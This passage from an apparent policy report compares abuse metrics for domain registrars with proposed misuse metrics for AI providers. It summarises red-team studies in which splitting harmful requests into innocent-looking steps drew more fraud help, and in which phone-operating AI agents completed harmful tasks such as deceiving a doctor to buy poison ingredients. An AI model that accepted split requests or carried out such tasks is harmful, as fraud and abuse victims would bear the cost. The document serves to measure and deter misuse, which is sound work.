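Complaints to ICANN are an even poorer measure. Phishing complaints about registrars rose from 1,189 in March 2026 to 3,988 in April, while first notices to registrars rose only from 17 to 30, according to ICANN's monthly enforcement figures (ICANN, 2026). In May, ICANN closed 5,034 phishing complaints as invalid or unactionable. In 2,853 of them the domain was already suspended, and in 2,110 there was no evidence that anyone had first reported the domain to the registrar or registry.

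*Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2026) describes the breach notice that the Bulgarian registrar MainReg received in January 2026. Domain Metrica had shown about 48% of MainReg's domains as reported for phishing in November 2025, and 45% on 5 January. The company had tripled in size in a year, to about 30,000 domains. ICANN's staff later mentioned a January notice, apparently the same one, about a registrar's failure to investigate reports on nearly 20,000 domains with alleged links to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. ICANN issued the notice under a different section of the contract, so it is not one of the four notices for DNS abuse.

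MainReg's phishing score improved by 63% between the quarters ending in October 2025 and January 2026, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026). The company's phishing domains fell by 55%, from about 19,000 to 8,614, and the rest of the improvement came from a 21% increase in its total number of domains. A company can therefore lower its rate by selling more domains without reducing phishing, so the rate is best read alongside the count. Most of the quarter had passed before the notice became public, so publicity can't explain the fall in phishing domains, although private pressure from ICANN may have contributed.

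### Speed or prevention

Registries, registrars and their suppliers argue that a fair measure of a company must include how it responds to abuse. CleanDNS's *DNS Abuse Research Methodology and Data Advocacy* cites the domain ending .xin, which Interisle had given the highest phishing score it had ever reported. CleanDNS handles abuse reports for the company that runs the technical systems behind .xin. It says it referred 44,326 verified cases for action within a day, and that the registry intervened in 79% of them. The number of reported domains peaked at about 32,000 in March 2025 and had fallen to 246 by July, two months before Interisle published its score.

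CleanDNS is right that a reader in September would have wanted to know that the wave was over. But its data support Interisle's count of 42,724 reported domains, since CleanDNS found 46,216 in the same twelve months. Its article also gives the time it took to refer a case but not the time it took to disable the domain, and this omission matters because CleanDNS sells the service whose speed it describes.

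Interisle answers this kind of argument by saying that prevention matters more. Aaron warns that abuse will grow with the new domain endings due from 2027 unless companies prevent it rather than just clean it up. The DNS Research Federation supports Interisle's earlier point that suspension often comes too late for victims. It notes that most phishing and malware attacks last a day or less, and some only two hours.

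A registrar can respond quickly to abuse complaints and still have a high rate of abuse. For April 2026, the registrar NiceNIC (2026) reported an average response time of 2.0 days and said it had paused 79.1% of the 10,314 domains in that month's complaints. In the quarter to January 2026, it had the highest phishing score in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Domain Registrars, November 1, 2025* (2026), with 92,588 phishing domains and 187,141 domains under management. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because a company that sells to many criminals has many domains to suspend, and each suspension improves its response record.

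Preventing abuse and responding to it quickly are different duties, so a ranking needs to measure both. ICANN's proposed reviews, which would cover five to seven companies a quarter, would rank companies by abuse and check whether reported domains go offline sooner. However, response time is counted from when a report is made, so a registrar with a confusing complaint form can look faster than one that makes reporting easy.

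ICANN has also considered requiring registrars to search for abuse. *ICANN meets June 8* (webhosting.today, 2026) describes a proposal to make a registrar that receives a valid report on one domain check the same customer's other domains. That would have helped against a buyer such as FUNNULL, which registered domains by the thousand. A registrar that did this well would suspend more domains than its competitors, so it should get credit for the suspensions rather than have them added to its abuse count.

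### Response measures for AI providers

The closest AI equivalent of time to takedown is the delay between an account's first harmful answer and its ban, which is already among the figures each provider should publish. The provider has to find that first answer by reading back through the account's history. Suppose a fraudster gets a first harmful answer on 1 March, the detector flags the account on 20 March and the provider bans it on 21 March. The delay is 20 days, but a provider that counts from the flag will report one day.

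Deleting old conversations also shortens the measured delay between the first harmful answer and the ban. A company that keeps records for 30 days can't measure a delay longer than that, so it should report how many banned accounts were already misusing the service on the oldest day it could check. Reporting the share of abusive accounts closed within one day and within seven days, in addition to the median delay, would also be useful.

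Another useful measure is the share of confirmed cases brought by outsiders that the provider had already found. If banks, police and other providers bring a company 100 confirmed frauds in a year, and it had already banned the accounts in 60 of them, its score is 60%. A company that never looks for misuse might score 5%. A provider would use the same method to estimate its classifier's coverage. Dividing the provider's own discoveries by all confirmed cases would be simpler, but a company could improve that figure by finding thousands of trivial cases or by discouraging complaints. Finding trivial cases doesn't raise the score based on outsiders' cases, because those cases are not among the 100.

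This measure is imprecise because few cases of harm can be traced to a provider. Even with 100 cases, a score of 60% could reflect a true share of anywhere from 50% to 69%. Complaints also come mostly from frauds that succeeded, so the measure mostly leaves out the frauds a provider stopped early. Outside bodies can produce more cases by running their own tests of providers.

### One set of harmful requests for every provider

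If an outside body sends the same harmful requests to every provider, the results do not depend on who each company's customers are or how hard it looks for misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has done this for fraud. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes more than 20,000 runs on 14 models. The testers posed as criminals of differing skill who tried, over several steps, to run romance scams, steal identities or impersonate a chief executive. They scored the answers against criteria written with police experts.

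Most responses (88.5%) gave little that a criminal could use directly. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and these came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking requests got more help than asking openly. AISI found no similar effect from a model's size or age. The test covered only text, so it does not show how much a fake voice or video would help a fraudster.

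In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone for a user. The requests ranged from sending abusive messages to buying drug ingredients. In the tests on real phones, a person had to approve each step and blocked the final harmful one, such as pressing "send".

| Model behind the agent | Refused at the first step, 1,381 tasks | Refused at some point on a real phone, 50 tasks | Completed on a real phone, same 50 tasks |
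|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and the others is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 tasks. Gemini and Seed differ by only three tasks, which is too few to show a real difference. The results also depend on how the request is presented. GUI-Owl identified 68.8% of the requests as harmful when the researchers asked whether they were, but refused none when given them as tasks. A provider's chatbot may pass a test that its agent would fail, so testers need to use each product as its customers do.

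A shared set of requests also reflects its creators' definition of misuse. Sun and colleagues based theirs on six laws and regulations, and about 12% of their original cases concern "social polarization", which includes arguing against marriage and showing off wealth. A model would lose marks for helping someone criticise marriage. A set for comparing providers should instead draw on categories that every provider already bans, such as fraud, break-ins and child sexual abuse.

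The set also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For each request for a phishing email, testers could include a request for a genuine notice from a bank to its customers, and publish the share of each kind that the provider refused. Most of the requests should stay secret and change regularly, for the same reason as the shared set of conversations for testing detectors.

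### Planting cases to find out who is looking

A refusal test doesn't reveal whether a provider notices misuse that gets past its model. For that, an outside body would have to plant known cases and see which ones the provider finds:

1. The providers agree to the tests in advance, since their rules forbid unauthorised ones, but they do not learn the dates or the accounts.
2. The body opens 200 accounts with each provider through the ordinary sign-up page. Each account follows a script, such as writing scam emails for an invented bank, and the results never leave the body's computers.
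3. After a month, each provider hands over the list of accounts it flagged or banned, with dates.
4. The body reveals its accounts. It calculates what share the provider caught and how long that took, and the provider removes the planted cases from its misuse count.

Suppose Provider A reports 0.8 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations and catches 160 of its 200 planted accounts, while Provider B reports 0.1 and catches 10 of its 200. A's reported rate is eight times B's, but A finds about 80% of cases and B about 5%, so the corrected rates are about 1.0 and 2.0. Allowing for chance, A's true rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 and B's is between 1.1 and 3.7, so B probably has more misuse as well as the worse detector. The calculation assumes that reviewers confirm the cases and that real offenders are about as easy to catch as planted ones.

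That second assumption is the weak point, because test scripts tend to be cruder than the work of a careful criminal. The share caught will therefore usually be too high. All companies face the same scripts, so the error matters less when comparing them, unless one company's offenders are unusually skilled. The body could reduce the error by copying the methods of offenders whom providers had already caught, and by planting some cases in other companies' apps, where the provider sees less of the user.

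A provider might also try to recognise the testers. Two hundred accounts that pay with the same bank's cards or connect from the same building would be easy to spot. It would be a warning sign if bans rose sharply in the test month and then fell, or if the provider caught most of the planted accounts but few of the frauds that banks report.

Regulators can use these results to reverse the incentive to hide misuse. They should choose companies for inspection based on their corrected misuse rate or a low share of planted accounts found, never on the number of cases they report. If a provider finds fewer than a quarter of the planted accounts, its rate should be published as "not measured", however low it is. Provider B then could not advertise its rate of 0.1, and the easiest way for it to get a publishable figure would be to start looking for misuse.
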